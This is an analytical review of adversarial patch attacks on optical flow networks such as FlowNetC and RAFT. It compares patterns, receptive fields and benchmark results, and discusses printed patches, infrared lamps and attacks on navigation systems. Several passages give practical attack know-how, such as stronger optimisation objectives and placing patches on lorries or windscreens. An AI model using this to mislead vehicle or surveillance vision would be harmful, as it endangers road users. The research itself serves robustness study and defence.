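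Schrodi and colleagues report only one figure for each version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance in training. They also tested only striped patches, and patches optimised against the altered networks might do more damage. The jump when both changes are made is probably too large to be chance, and it appears with all four patch sizes.

### A checkerboard that did almost nothing

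A black and white checkerboard barely affected FlowNetC when Scheurer and colleagues tried one. If repeating patterns with strong contrast make the network fail, the checkerboard should have worked as well as stripes.

They had drawn it for a different purpose, while studying the two filters that remove abrupt brightness changes. They suspected that the filters were damaging ordinary parts of the street scene. The filters measure each area relative to the strongest changes in the image, so they should filter a patch full of extreme changes and leave everything else intact.

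As a control, they also tested the checkerboard on undefended networks. For FlowNetC, the error outside the patch was 1.19 pixels with the checkerboard and 73.74 with an optimised patch. The same gap appears in their supplementary results, where the error against the true flow was 15.42 pixels without a patch, 16.21 with the checkerboard and 84.48 with the optimised patch.

Patch size can't explain why the stripes did so much more harm, since the checkerboard was 100 pixels wide and the stripes 102. Position probably doesn't explain it either. Scheurer and colleagues followed the 2019 protocol, which places patches at random, while the largest error increases for stripes come from the worst position. But even at the median position, stripes doubled FlowNetC's error, raising it by 11.91 pixels, compared with 0.79 for a randomly placed checkerboard.

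The choice of score does not account for the gap either. Scheurer and colleagues compared the attacked flow with the network's clean prediction and left out the patch, whereas Schrodi and colleagues compared it with the true flow and included the patch. But the checkerboard looks nearly harmless against either reference. If the stripes were equally harmless outside the patch, almost all of the 11.91-pixel rise would have to come from the 2% of the image they cover, and the average error there would have to be more than 500 pixels.

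That leaves the pattern itself and the way each group ran FlowNetC. Two features of a checkerboard might weaken it:

- **Size of the squares.** Scheurer and colleagues wanted the strongest possible brightness changes, which calls for small squares. Schrodi and colleagues found that narrow stripes work better than wide ones, but a pattern can also be too fine. FlowNetC's first layer combines areas of 7 × 7 pixels and could average very small squares to grey.
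- **Direction.** Each row of a checkerboard is the reverse of the row above. A filter that detects vertical edges over several rows gets opposite signals from neighbouring rows, and these tend to cancel. Squares of the same colour line up only along the diagonals, and Schrodi and colleagues found that diagonal stripes do less harm than vertical or horizontal ones.

The set-ups may also have differed. FlowNetC's error of 15.42 pixels without a patch is closer to the 14.52 that Schrodi and colleagues measured with the wrong input scaling than to their 11.50 with the correct scaling. Scheurer and colleagues may have kept the 2019 scaling, although a different image size could also have raised the error. The wrong scaling would make the result harder to explain, because stronger contrast should have made the checkerboard more harmful.

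The smooth patches that Scheurer and colleagues optimised to evade the two filters still gave undefended FlowNetC outside-patch errors of 50.46 and 56.56 pixels. Smooth patterns can therefore be very harmful, even though a sharp repeating pattern can be nearly harmless. The ambiguous-match explanation can account for both results only in a narrower form, in which a pattern has to produce strong, similar features after encoding, at displacements that the correlation layer compares. A pattern that looks repetitive to a person may not do this. Testing stripes and checkerboards of several sizes on the same copy of FlowNetC, at the same positions, would show whether this narrower explanation is right.

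### Why small receptive fields protect image classifiers

Research on image classification seems to favor small receptive fields over wide ones. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) defends classifiers against patches by shrinking their receptive fields.

A typical classifier computes feature vectors across the image, each of which amounts to a local vote for a class, and averages them. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, each feature vector has a receptive field of 483 × 483 pixels, so even a small patch falls within most of the receptive fields. A patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of wrong local votes on ImageNet photographs from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the final answer was wrong for 99.9% of the images. When the receptive field is 17 × 17 pixels, the patch can affect only the votes near it.

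By this count, Robust FlowNetC should be more vulnerable than the original FlowNetC. The original's receptive field is 31 pixels wide, so a 102-pixel patch can affect feature vectors in an area about 133 pixels square. Robust FlowNetC's field is 103 pixels wide, which makes the area about 205 pixels square, or 2.4 times as large.

Classifiers and flow networks use feature vectors differently. A classifier can discard a few local votes because the remaining ones still identify the object. In a flow network, each feature vector has to single out one position among hundreds of candidates. Where the patch is striped, a vector can do this only if it also includes some of the kerb beside the patch. A wide receptive field therefore lets the patch affect more vectors but gives each one more usable information. Xiang and colleagues also note that a feature vector depends much more on the centre of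 its field than on the edges, so many of the additional vectors change very little.

A narrow receptive field before matching wouldn't confine the damage in FlowNetC, because the correlation layer compares each position with others up to 160 pixels away. Limiting the receptive field of the final features protects a classifier. In a flow network, that final field always includes both the field before matching and the search range, so a designer can't combine a wide view for matching with a very narrow final field.

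The two cases do share another weakness. Xiang and colleagues found that a small receptive field isn't sufficient for a classifier either, since a patch can produce a few extremely large values that dominate the average. They therefore detect and mask abnormally large features before adding up the rest. Large values may cause the same problem after FlowNetC's correlation layer, where strong scores from the patch can outweigh weak but correct ones from the road. Masking them would be harder in a flow network, which still has to estimate motion for the masked pixels.

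### Separating the source from the amplifier

Some of the disagreement comes from using "cause" to mean either the source of the error, where false motion first appears, or an amplifier, which is any part of the network that makes the false motion larger or carries it further. The feature swap locates the source in FlowNetC's matching stage. Schrodi and colleagues accept that the decoder may amplify the error, so the remaining dispute is about how much it adds.

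A rough comparison with the altered RAFT suggests that much of FlowNetC's failure depends on what happens after the encoder. With both changes, RAFT has the same encoder as FlowNetC and no context encoder, but it refines its flow repeatedly instead of passing the scores through an encoder-decoder. Stripes 102 pixels wide raised its error by 12.79 pixels at the worst position and 0.70 at the median, compared with 34.62 and 11.91 for FlowNetC.

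That comparison can't isolate the decoder's effect, because RAFT also searches the whole frame, uses averaged versions of its cost volume and was trained differently. The order reverses for the smallest patch, where 25-pixel stripes at the worst position raised the altered RAFT's error by 7.28 pixels and FlowNetC's by 5.16. This may be because RAFT can find false matches much further away.

A better experiment would keep FlowNetC's encoder and correlation layer fixed and train three networks to turn the same matching scores into flow. One would use the original encoder-decoder, another would have a small receptive field and no coarse feature maps, and a third would refine its estimate repeatedly, as RAFT does. All three would need the same training data and side-branch features, and similar accuracy without a patch. Each would then receive the same false matches from a striped patch, and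 a noise patch would show how much error comes from covering part of the scene. If the error outside the patch were similar in all three, the encoder-decoder would contribute little to it. If the error were large only in the original, Ranjan and colleagues would be right that the encoder-decoder spreads it, even though it begins in the matching.

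## Whether RAFT and later networks resist patches

The main change in Robust FlowNetC was to take in a wide area of the image before matching, which many networks already did. Schrodi and colleagues therefore argue that these networks resist self-similar patches because of their design. If so, the 2019 attack mainly exposed a weakness in one early network, and later designs had mostly removed that weakness, probably to improve accuracy.

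### Seven networks under the same attack

The broadest support for this view comes from Scheurer and colleagues, who optimised 100-pixel patches separately for seven networks. For each network, they tried up to ten combinations of optimiser, step size and method of keeping the colours within range, and made four patches with each. Most patches went through 2,500 rounds of optimisation, but those for FlowFormer went through 1,000 because the network is slow to run. They then used the most harmful combination for each network.

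The table gives the error outside the patch, in pixels, measured against the network's clean prediction. The checkerboard column is for the hand-drawn pattern that had little effect on FlowNetC. HD1K is another set of street scenes. Scheurer and colleagues halved the size of its frames and made new patches for it.

| Network | KITTI, optimised patch | KITTI, checkerboard | HD1K, optimised patch |
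|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.74 | 1.19 | 67.24 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 1.78 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| SpyNet | 1.48 | 1.15 | 0.36 |
| PWC-Net | 2.17 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| RAFT | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| GMA | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| FlowFormer | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

On KITTI, FlowNetC's average error is more than 200 times RAFT's. RAFT's average of 0.33 pixels could still be consistent with a large error, but only in a very small area. A ring 20 pixels wide around a 100-pixel patch covers about 1.6% of a KITTI frame. If all of RAFT's error were in that ring, it would average about 20 pixels there. FlowNetC's error would have to average about 4,500 pixels in the same ring, so it must extend much further.

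Part of even these small errors probably doesn't come from the adversarial pattern. Scheurer and colleagues found that the two patch-removal defences worsened every tested network except FlowNetC, and they also made two kinds of patch to get past those defences. On the undefended FlowFormer, these patches caused errors of 0.44 and 0.45 pixels, almost the same as the checkerboard's 0.44. The errors from all three patterns were between 0.25 and 0.27 pixels on undefended GMA, and between 0.19 and 0.25 on undefended RAFT. Since such different patterns have such similar effects, the most likely cause is that any object of that size hides some of the scene and disturbs the flow around its edge. Subtracting the checkerboard's error leaves 0.13 pixels for FlowFormer's optimised patch, 0.14 for RAFT's and 0.31 for GMA's.

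Some of the newer networks' advantage over PWC-Net may come from their training data. Without a patch, RAFT's error on KITTI was 0.63 pixels in Scheurer and colleagues' tests. GMA and FlowFormer had similarly low errors, while PWC-Net's was 13.26. When Schrodi and colleagues used a version of RAFT that had not been trained on KITTI, its error was 5.86. Scheurer and colleagues therefore probably used versions of RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer that had been trained on KITTI, perhaps on the test scenes themselves.

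All the networks except FlowNetC did well on HD1K, so the main finding holds on both HD1K and KITTI, but the order of the robust networks differs. FlowFormer's error on HD1K was 0.22 pixels, almost the same as Robust FlowNetC's 0.23 and PWC-Net's 0.25, whereas on KITTI its error was about a quarter of PWC-Net's.

### Correct motion on the patch

Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the newer networks resist patches because they are accurate. In their example scenes, RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer estimate zero motion on the patch, which the researchers describe as recognising a static object, and the flow around it stays correct. SpyNet, PWC-Net and Robust FlowNetC also estimate roughly zero motion there, but less precisely, and the patch's estimated motion spreads into the surrounding area. FlowNetC gets the flow wrong across the whole frame.

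A bleed of this kind would be enough to explain the scores of the newest networks. The clean vectors on these scenes average about 32 pixels in length, based on the earlier estimate for RAFT. If a network wrongly extended the patch's zero motion to a ring 20 pixels wide, its error outside the patch would be about 0.53 pixels, close to the scores of GMA and FlowFormer. A ring 13 pixels wide would be enough to produce RAFT's score.

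However, RAFT's flow field starts at zero. If the matching scores on a patch are ambiguous and the network makes no correction, the result is the same as if it had correctly found a static object. A patch that moves between the frames would distinguish these cases, because zero flow would then be wrong.

Schrodi and colleagues tested Robust FlowNetC with a patch that moved as if it were part of the street. At the worst position, the error rose from 12.16 to 13.60 pixels with a 102-pixel patch, and from 12.11 to 14.57 with a 153-pixel one. They traced the increase to patches near the edge of the first frame that had left the picture by the second. Robust FlowNetC's resistance therefore doesn't depend on the patch being still, but the test didn't include RAFT, GMA or FlowFormer.

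RAFT's repeated refinement may also protect it. Garcia-Duran and colleagues found that more iterations made RAFT more robust to white-box attacks on the texture of an approaching object. But refinement needs a correct match, and an attack can remove it. In a study by You and colleagues, who flashed infrared lamps on a moving object, RAFT's output was scored for how blank it was, with 1 meaning no motion at all. Between 5 and 15 iterations, the score without an attack fell from 0.900 to 0.814 as more of the motion appeared. With the lamps flashing, it fell only from 0.935 to 0.912. The lamps change the object's brightness from one frame to the next, so its surface no longer matches between frames. A printed patch doesn't do this, so the lamps are a different and perhaps harder problem for RAFT.

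### Where a patch still does harm

Schrodi and colleagues also plotted location maps, which show the error for each position of a 102-pixel patch. The maps vary widely from frame to frame. PWC-Net and RAFT are robust on average but sometimes highly sensitive, especially where the image contains large motion, such as a fast-moving car.

This is partly because endpoint error grows with the amount of true motion that the patch erases. If the motion of a still patch spreads to a pixel that should have moved by 5 pixels, the error there is 5 pixels, and if the pixel should have moved by 80, the error is 80. A patch may also hide the part of a fast object that would have been easiest to match. FlowNetC fails differently. The striped patch harmed it more in areas without motion, where there is little true motion to erase, so its errors there must come from false motion, as the ambiguous-match explanation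 predicts.

The table gives the error for the three networks that show the range most clearly, with hand-drawn stripes placed at the worst position in each frame.

| Network | No patch | 25 px | 51 px | 102 px | 153 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 5.86 | 7.08 | 7.44 | 8.69 | 8.96 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 14.82 | 16.10 | 16.87 | 16.26 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 13.80 | 19.10 | 21.63 | 24.35 |

RAFT has by far the lowest errors, but some of the damage must still lie outside the patch. The 25-pixel patch covers about 0.1% of the frame and raises RAFT's average error by 1.22 pixels. If the patch area accounted for all of that increase, the error there would have to rise by an average of about 1,200 pixels, nearly the width of the frame. Even if the patch covered 0.2% of the labelled pixels, the rise would have to be about 600 pixels.

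Damage outside the patch doesn't have to come from the stripes, though, because even a noise patch does harm at the worst position. Schrodi and colleagues published no noise control for RAFT, but their other results suggest that noise might cause much of the same error. At 102 pixels, the stripes gave an error of 8.69 and the optimised patch 8.48. At 153 pixels, the figures were 8.96 and 9.01. Two unrelated patterns probably wouldn't give such similar errors if the pattern caused most of the harm.

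Schrodi and colleagues don't regard the worst patch positions as a serious threat. They say an attacker would struggle to exploit them in a physical scene, and that the resulting errors resemble those that already occur in difficult frames. The first point is right for a single frame, because someone who sticks a patch on a wall can't choose where it will appear in the image. But a camera on a passing car records the patch at many positions, and some of them may cause large errors. The second point is reassuring only if the system using the flow can already cope with such errors.

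### Whether anyone has found the worst patch

A high error under attack proves that a network is vulnerable, but a low error shows only that the patches tried so far did little harm. Results on FlowNet2 show the risk of relying on a low error. At 102 pixels, stripes raised its worst-case error about five times as much as the optimised patch did. Even 25-pixel stripes did more harm than a 153-pixel optimised patch (an error of 13.80 against 13.36), although the optimised patch has more than 35 times the area.

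The stripes also harmed FlowNetS more than the optimised patch did, but they harmed PWC-Net and FlowNetC less. Neither method is therefore reliably stronger, and a patch that does more harm than either may exist for any of these networks.

The measured error also depends on the optimiser's settings. Scheurer and colleagues tried ten combinations on FlowNetC, and the average error ranged from 8.22 to 76.28 pixels. The lowest error came from a combination that clipped colours to the allowed range. With the same optimiser and step size but a smooth formula for keeping colours in range, the error was 60.62 pixels. Testing with only the lowest-scoring combination might therefore have made FlowNetC seem fairly robust.

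This search is the best evidence that RAFT's low score is not just a result of the settings chosen. Across the ten combinations, RAFT's average error ranged from 0.24 to 0.34 pixels. On FlowNet2, the optimised patch fell short by a factor of five. If a better search found patches five times as harmful to RAFT as the best one so far, its outside-patch error would still be only about 1.7 pixels, which is lower than PWC-Net's current score. But all ten combinations minimised the same cosine, so they could all have missed the same kind of patch.

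One weakness of the cosine against a robust network is that it hardly changes while two vectors point in almost the same direction. Turning a vector from 1° to 2° away from the clean prediction lowers the cosine by less than 0.0005, while turning it from 90° to 91° lowers it by 0.017, nearly 40 times as much. In FlowNetC, a random first patch may already turn many vectors far enough to give the optimiser a clear gradient. In RAFT, almost every vector outside the patch still agrees with the clean prediction, so most of the frame contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

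The settings that worked best fit this account. One optimiser changes each pixel of the patch in proportion to its estimated effect, so it makes little progress when the effects are tiny. The other uses only the sign of the effect and changes every pixel by the same amount. The proportional method produced the most harmful patches for FlowNetC, and the sign method did so for all six of the more robust networks. Fixed steps help with tiny effects, but the cosine still lacks information about vectors that haven't yet moved.

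The cosine also changes more for a given error in slow parts of the scene. A sideways error of 1 pixel turns a 2-pixel vector by about 27° but a 60-pixel vector by only 1°. The location maps suggest that RAFT and PWC-Net are most sensitive near fast motion, where the cosine changes least.

An objective that minimises the distance in pixels between the output and the reversed flow would avoid both problems, because it pulls the output strongly from the start. Schmalfuss and colleagues found this kind of objective much stronger than the cosine when they attacked RAFT by slightly altering every pixel, a type of attack to which accurate networks can be highly vulnerable. Nobody appears to have published the same test with patches on RAFT. In the closest experiment, Schrodi and colleagues used squared error to optimise a patch against Robust FlowNetC, and it did little more harm than their cosine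 patch.

The search for a patch has been fairly limited in other ways too. Attacks use backward passes through the network to find how each pixel affects the output. According to the supplement by Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, the 2019 patch attack makes two such passes per step, while their own attack makes ten. Schrodi and colleagues optimised their patches for random positions and only afterwards looked for the worst position in each frame. A patch optimised from the start for one sensitive position, such as beside a fast-moving car, might do more damage there.

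Scheurer and colleagues also tuned each patch to a single network. In 2019, however, the universal patch, made with FlowNet2 and PWC-Net, harmed FlowNetC more than some of the patches tuned to FlowNetC did, even though tuning to a single network should be the easiest case for an attacker. Adding a second network can evidently produce patterns that the optimiser would otherwise miss. Optimising one patch against RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer together would show whether this also happens with newer designs.

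Schrodi and colleagues conclude that flow networks are robust in practice as long as attackers have no access to the images the camera is recording. For patches, the results support only the narrower claim that RAFT and its successors resist stripes and the optimised patches tried so far. Their robustness also depends on design details, since RAFT became vulnerable when given FlowNetC's encoder and no context encoder.

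### Whether attention could carry the error further

GMA and FlowFormer can pass information across the whole frame in a single step, which might give a patch a new way to affect distant pixels. GMA shares motion between positions that look alike, so a patch that the network represents much like asphalt could spread its zero motion to the road throughout the frame.

In principle, a small patch can dominate the weighted average that attention computes. A 100-pixel patch covers about 1.7% of a KITTI frame, so with equal weights it would contribute 1.7% of the result. To contribute half, each position on the patch would need about 58 times the weight of a position elsewhere. Attention weights are usually proportional to the exponential of a similarity score, and e⁴ is about 55, so a score roughly 4 higher would be enough. It is unknown whether any printable pattern can score that much higher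 than real asphalt.

The patterns that confuse matching are poorly suited to spreading errors through attention. High-contrast stripes look unlike anything else in the street, so distant positions should give them little weight. An attacker would need a patch whose features in the attention module resemble those of the road, but which still produces the wrong motion. Attention can also limit the damage, because a position next to the patch can take its motion from similar road further away.

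Comparing GMA with RAFT is close to a controlled test of attention, and the results are mixed. With optimised patches on KITTI, the error outside the patch was 0.56 pixels for GMA and 0.33 for RAFT. The gap was much smaller with the checkerboard, at 0.25 against 0.19, so the optimised patches may exploit a weakness in GMA that RAFT doesn't have. GMA's error also varied more with the optimiser's settings, from 0.28 to 0.61 pixels. On HD1K, however, GMA's error was lower than RAFT's, at 0.07 against 0.11.

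If attention does carry the error further, the effect on the average error has been a fraction of a pixel. The average can't show whether that error is close to the patch or on similar-looking surfaces far away, but a plot of GMA's error against distance from the patch would, ideally for patches optimised to resemble the road.

### Networks without patch tests

There is little evidence about more recent designs. No patch results seem to have been published for GMFlow (2022), which matches each position against the whole second frame, or for SEA-RAFT (2024), a simpler and more accurate variant of RAFT. SEA-RAFT might be expected to resist patches as RAFT does because the two are similar, but the altered versions of RAFT show that changing the encoder can matter a lot.

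Benchmarks have not filled this gap. Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues (2025) designed *FlowBench* to test the reliability of many flow methods in a uniform way. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024), which compares such benchmarks, lists FlowBench's coverage as mixed datasets, common image corruptions and adversarial attacks, but does not mention patches.

Semi-transparent patches might also be a harder test. *Hidden Patch Attacks for Optical Flow* (Wortman, 2021) describes patches that an attacker could print on clear film and stick to almost any object. Wortman varied the transparency during optimisation so that a single patch would work on any background. His summary includes no error figures and doesn't identify the network he attacked, so it isn't evidence about RAFT either way.

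Such a patch would be a good test of whether accurate networks cope by finding the patch's true motion. If clear film stays still in front of a moving street, each pixel under it mixes two motions, and neither is the only correct answer. The film's outline is also fainter than a solid disc's, which may make it harder for a network to separate the two motions. But transparency lowers the pattern's contrast, and low-contrast stripes did much less harm to FlowNetC.

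*WAFT* (Wang and Deng, 2025) describes the network that differs most from the tested designs. It resembles RAFT but has no cost volume. Instead, it warps the second frame's features with the current flow estimate at high resolution, compares them with the first frame's and corrects the flow. Wang and Deng report first place on the *Sintel*, KITTI and Spring benchmarks, so a cost volume is evidently not necessary for high accuracy. WAFT also appears not to have been tested against patches.

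Without a cost volume, a patch can't create false matching scores at distant positions. Each position is compared only with the place its current flow estimate points to, so a distant patch usually isn't involved. SpyNet and FlowNetS have no cost volume either, and both are fairly robust. But a repeating pattern is still ambiguous after warping. If stripes repeat every 8 pixels and the flow on them is wrong by exactly 8, the warped stripes line up perfectly with the originals and the comparison shows no error. The network could then detect the mistake only from the patch's edges or surroundings, and whether the wrong flow spread beyond the patch would depend on the layers that make the corrections.

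## Whether patches work in physical scenes

Nearly all published tests of flow patches paste the pattern into recorded frames with software. Scheurer and colleagues still call patches a realistic threat, because one pattern works at many positions and angles and an attacker can print it. Ranjan and colleagues suggest sticking a patch on a car's windscreen, a traffic sign or another vehicle. The attacker may not need access to the network, since a universal patch or hand-drawn stripes can make FlowNetC fail.

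### The printed patch

In 2019, Ranjan and colleagues printed their universal patch at 1,200 dots per inch, scaled to eight times its size in the image. They fixed it in place in a real scene, filmed it with both a still and a moving camera, and ran FlowNetC and FlowNet2 on the video. FlowNetC failed equally badly whether or not the camera moved, while the attack on FlowNet2 worked better when it did. When a person in the scene covered the patch, its effect on FlowNetC disappeared.

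Covering the patch is a control that rules out the room, the lighting and the camera as causes of the error. But any bold poster might have caused the same error, and filming an ordinary one would have tested this.

Ranjan and colleagues published no error figures for the demonstration, nor the patch's printed width or its distance from the camera. They had no laser measurements of the true flow, but when the camera is still, the true flow of a motionless background is zero, so they could have reported the average length of the predicted vectors there as the error. The demonstration therefore shows that a printed patch can make FlowNetC fail, but not how often or from how far away.

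The incorrect input scaling in the 2019 tests may also have helped the printed patch. Ink on paper rarely covers a camera's full brightness range. If the patch's black and white appear in the image as 0.2 and 0.7 instead of 0 and 1, it has half the contrast. The incorrect scaling doubled the contrast, so if Ranjan and colleagues also used it for the video, it could have restored the contrast lost in printing. Nobody appears to have repeated the demonstration with the correct scaling.

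### Simulating a patch on a sign, wall or car

To measure errors with realistic motion, Ranjan and colleagues simulated a patch fixed to a stationary object in KITTI's street scenes. KITTI's stereo cameras let them place the patch in front of the other objects, because nearby points shift more between the left and right views than distant ones. They used the camera's recorded motion to calculate where the patch's points would appear in the second frame. They then calculated the homography, the transformation that relates two views of a flat surface, and used it to reshape the patch.

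For example, suppose a camera has a focal length of 700 pixels, so an object 1 metre wide covers 700 pixels at a distance of 1 metre. A patch 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right appears 140 pixels right of the image centre. If the car drives 1 metre forward, the patch is 9 metres ahead and appears about 156 pixels from the centre. In the image, it has moved 16 pixels and become 11% larger.

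Ranjan et al. show examples with the patch on a traffic sign, a wall and a car. They calculate the patch's motion from the camera's motion alone, so the car example is realistic only if the car is parked. The attack still worked on FlowNetC and FlowNet2 when the patch moved realistically, but the simulation leaves out the effects of ink, lighting and focus. You et al. list camera noise and the limited colours of printers among the reasons digital attacks often fail in the physical world.

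### Distance and focus

A patch also looks smaller from further away. Its width in the image is

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance.

With the same camera, a patch 1 metre wide appears 25 pixels wide at 28 metres, 50 at 14 metres and 100 at 7 metres. Pasted stripes give a rough idea of the harm at each distance. At the median position, stripes 25 pixels wide hardly changed FlowNetC's error, those 51 pixels wide raised it by more than a third, and those 102 pixels wide doubled it. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 14 metres in about a second, so a camera taking ten frames a second would record only about ten frames in which such a patch typically does much harm.

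The attacker also can't choose the most harmful position in each frame, and it isn't easy to make a patch that works over a wide range of distances. Ranjan and colleagues varied the patch's size by only 5% during optimisation, and they write that allowing larger changes in scale and orientation takes a lot of computation.

A patch on the back of a lorry avoids much of this problem. If a car follows 14 metres behind, its camera could record the patch for minutes. A patch 1 metre wide stays about 50 pixels wide at that distance and hardly moves in the image, much like the patches in the original optimisation.

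A sticker on the windscreen also stays the same size, but it would probably be out of focus. When a camera focuses on the distant road, each point on the windscreen blurs into a disc about as wide as the lens opening. At 10 centimetres from the lens, a sticker 7 millimetres wide covers 50 pixels. Stripes 4 pixels wide would measure about 0.6 millimetres, and a lens opening of 2 millimetres would blur them into an even grey. A smooth pattern with larger features might survive the blur better, and an attacker could also include the blur when optimising the patch.

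The strongest argument that patches pose no practical threat is that the vulnerable networks are old. FlowNetC dates from 2015 and FlowNet2 from 2016, and RAFT and its successors mostly resist pasted patches. Printing the same pattern would probably make it even less harmful to them, since printing reduces contrast, but no one appears to have published a test of RAFT with a printed patch.

### Patches that move or leave the frame

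Schrodi and colleagues also tested a moving patch on Robust FlowNetC, the version with a larger receptive field before matching. They shifted the patch by up to 50 pixels between frames and rotated it freely. The flow around it changed very little, even though the patch could move in the opposite direction to the street.

The network didn't estimate the patch's rotation correctly, so its estimate of the patch's motion was slightly wrong. When a 102-pixel patch turns by 90°, points on opposite sides of its rim move about 72 pixels in opposite directions, so no single displacement describes its motion. This problem matters little for signs and walls, which hardly rotate between frames.

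The error at the worst position was 1.44 pixels higher when a 102-pixel-wide patch moved with the street than when it stayed still, and 2.46 pixels higher for a 153-pixel-wide patch. The increase came from patches that had left the picture by the second frame, so the network had no correct match to find for them.

The extra error could lie entirely within the patch. A round 102-pixel patch covers about 1.7% of the frame, so error there would need to rise by an average of 87 pixels to account for the whole increase. For the larger patch, the rise would need to be 66 pixels. Errors of that size are plausible because objects near the edge of a driving scene can move far between frames. Any sign or parked car that leaves the picture causes the same difficulty without an attacker, so this is a general weakness of two-frame matching.

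### Flashing infrared lights

In July 2026, You and colleagues reported a different kind of physical attack on RAFT and PWC-Net, which uses infrared lights to hide a moving object. The lights are invisible to people but show up on a camera that has no infrared filter. The researchers suggest that a thief could use such lights to get past a camera that detects motion, or that a driver could use them to avoid traffic police.

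The lights break brightness constancy, so corresponding points no longer look alike. A printed patch largely preserves brightness constancy but misleads FlowNetC by creating too many good matches.

You et al. mounted nine infrared lights on a plastic plate that moved along a short track in front of a camera. To find harmful brightness settings, they stopped the plate at each position and ran a genetic algorithm, which tries many settings, keeps the best, and combines and randomly alters them to make new ones. This avoids calculating how each light affects the network's output, which would be difficult for a physical process. The search was too slow for a moving object, so they trained a small network on its results to choose each new setting from the previous one in real time.

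They scored the flow in two ways instead of measuring endpoint error. One was a blankness score, on which 1 means no visible motion. With RAFT running 12 iterations, the score was 0.820 without the attack and 0.919 with it, so the attack cut the gap between the score and 1 from 0.180 to 0.081. If the score rises evenly as motion disappears, the lights hid a little over half of the visible motion.

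The other score is harder to interpret. You et al. define it as 1 minus the average variation within small areas of the flow, but describe a high value as a sign of chaotic flow. By that formula, chaotic flow should score low and a blank field should score 1, so the increase they measured at 12 iterations, from 0.924 to 0.982, probably reflects missing motion too.

They also varied the conditions:

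- **Surrounding light.** The attack worked best at medium brightness. In brighter light, the infrared lights contributed less to how the plate looked. They used LED lamps for this test, and sunlight contains far more infrared than most white LEDs, so the attack could be harder outdoors.
- **Speed.** As the plate's speed rose from 6 to 33 centimetres a second, RAFT's blankness score under attack fell from 0.929 to 0.838. You and colleagues list no unattacked scores for these speeds, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from a weaker attack and how much from the plate's larger motion.
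- **Distance.** Moving the camera from 30 to 120 centimetres away made little difference. PWC-Net's blankness scores stayed between 0.858 and 0.909, and RAFT's were similar.

This is useful evidence that a physical attack can weaken RAFT's estimate of an object's motion, at least on a small laboratory rig. It does not show that the error spreads, because You et al. aimed to hide the plate's motion and did not measure errors beyond the plate separately. They also did not compare their trained pattern with switching all nine lights on and off, so the benefit of the search over plain flashing is unknown.

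### Effects on action recognition

A wrong flow field is dangerous only if it changes what a larger system does. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from action recognition, in which a program labels what people are doing in a video. Many such programs use one network to process single frames and another to process a series of flow fields.

In *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier that recognizes actions from optical flow. The system ran FlowNet2 on 11 consecutive frames and passed the ten flow fields to the classifier, which chose among 101 actions such as archery and playing the violin. They calculated how each pixel affected the final label and added faint noise to whole frames. At the weakest setting, this cut accuracy from 74.01% to 25.74%. A stronger version altered one frame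 at a time and recalculated the noise after each. It cut accuracy to 3.80% and needed about three altered frames per successful attack.

Two classical flow methods were much less sensitive to the weakest noise. When the noise was calculated for FlowNet2, the accuracy of a classifier using the Farneback method fell only from 68.94% to 68.26% at the weakest setting, but it fell to 28.01% at the strongest. Stronger noise can therefore affect a system even when the attacker can't access its flow method.

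These results show that an attacker can change a program's decision through its flow estimate. They are weak evidence about patches, because the attacker has to alter the digital video directly. Inkawhich and colleagues also optimised the noise to change the label and didn't report how wrong the flow became. The size of the flow error can't be inferred from the changed label, because a small, well-chosen change in the flow might mislead the classifier, while a large error in an unimportant part of the frame might have no effect.

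Anand and colleagues (2020) proposed protecting action recognition from patch attacks by detecting the patch and painting over it. Scheurer and colleagues point out that the patches used to test this defence were made without knowledge of it, so the tests didn't show whether it would stop an attacker who expected it. They also note that the evaluation didn't measure how the defence affects the optical flow itself.

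Scheurer and colleagues measured how two defences affect RAFT's error on KITTI frames without a patch. Painting over suspicious areas raised the error from 0.63 to 1.36 pixels, and an older defence that darkens them raised it to 1.42. A system built on RAFT that used either defence would more than double its flow error on ordinary frames to stop patches that hardly affect it.

### Cars and drones

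For navigation, the closest tests involve visual odometry, which estimates a camera's movement from its video. Some visual odometry systems calculate optical flow first. In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022) studied patches placed in the scene to mislead autonomous navigation, and reported that the patches significantly affected a visual odometry model's margin of error.

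Nemcovsky and colleagues also accounted for the loss of contrast that the 2019 simulation ignored. They used printed black and white markers in their recorded frames to estimate the darkest and lightest values that a patch printed on the same material could reach, and they adjusted for uneven lighting. Their results concern estimated camera motion, though, not the spread of error across a flow field.

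In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori attacked visual odometry for driving in simulation, using a patch whose content moves steadily in one direction. They report serious deviations in the estimated position. Their target was a feature-based system, which tracks distinctive points instead of using a network to estimate flow for every pixel. A moving display is also a different kind of deception, because its content really does move in the image, and the system errs if it attributes that motion to its own movement.

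Researchers have also misled the optical-flow sensors of two consumer drones by manipulating their visual input, but that attack targeted the classical Lucas–Kanade method. There appears to be no published test in which a patch made to attack a flow network changed the path of a complete driving or drone system.

The outcome of such a test would depend partly on how far the error spreads. Programs that estimate a camera's movement from flow often search for the movement that fits most of the vectors and discard the rest. This works if a patch corrupts 2% of the frame, but if it corrupts half, as some patches do with FlowNetC, the correct vectors may no longer be in the majority.
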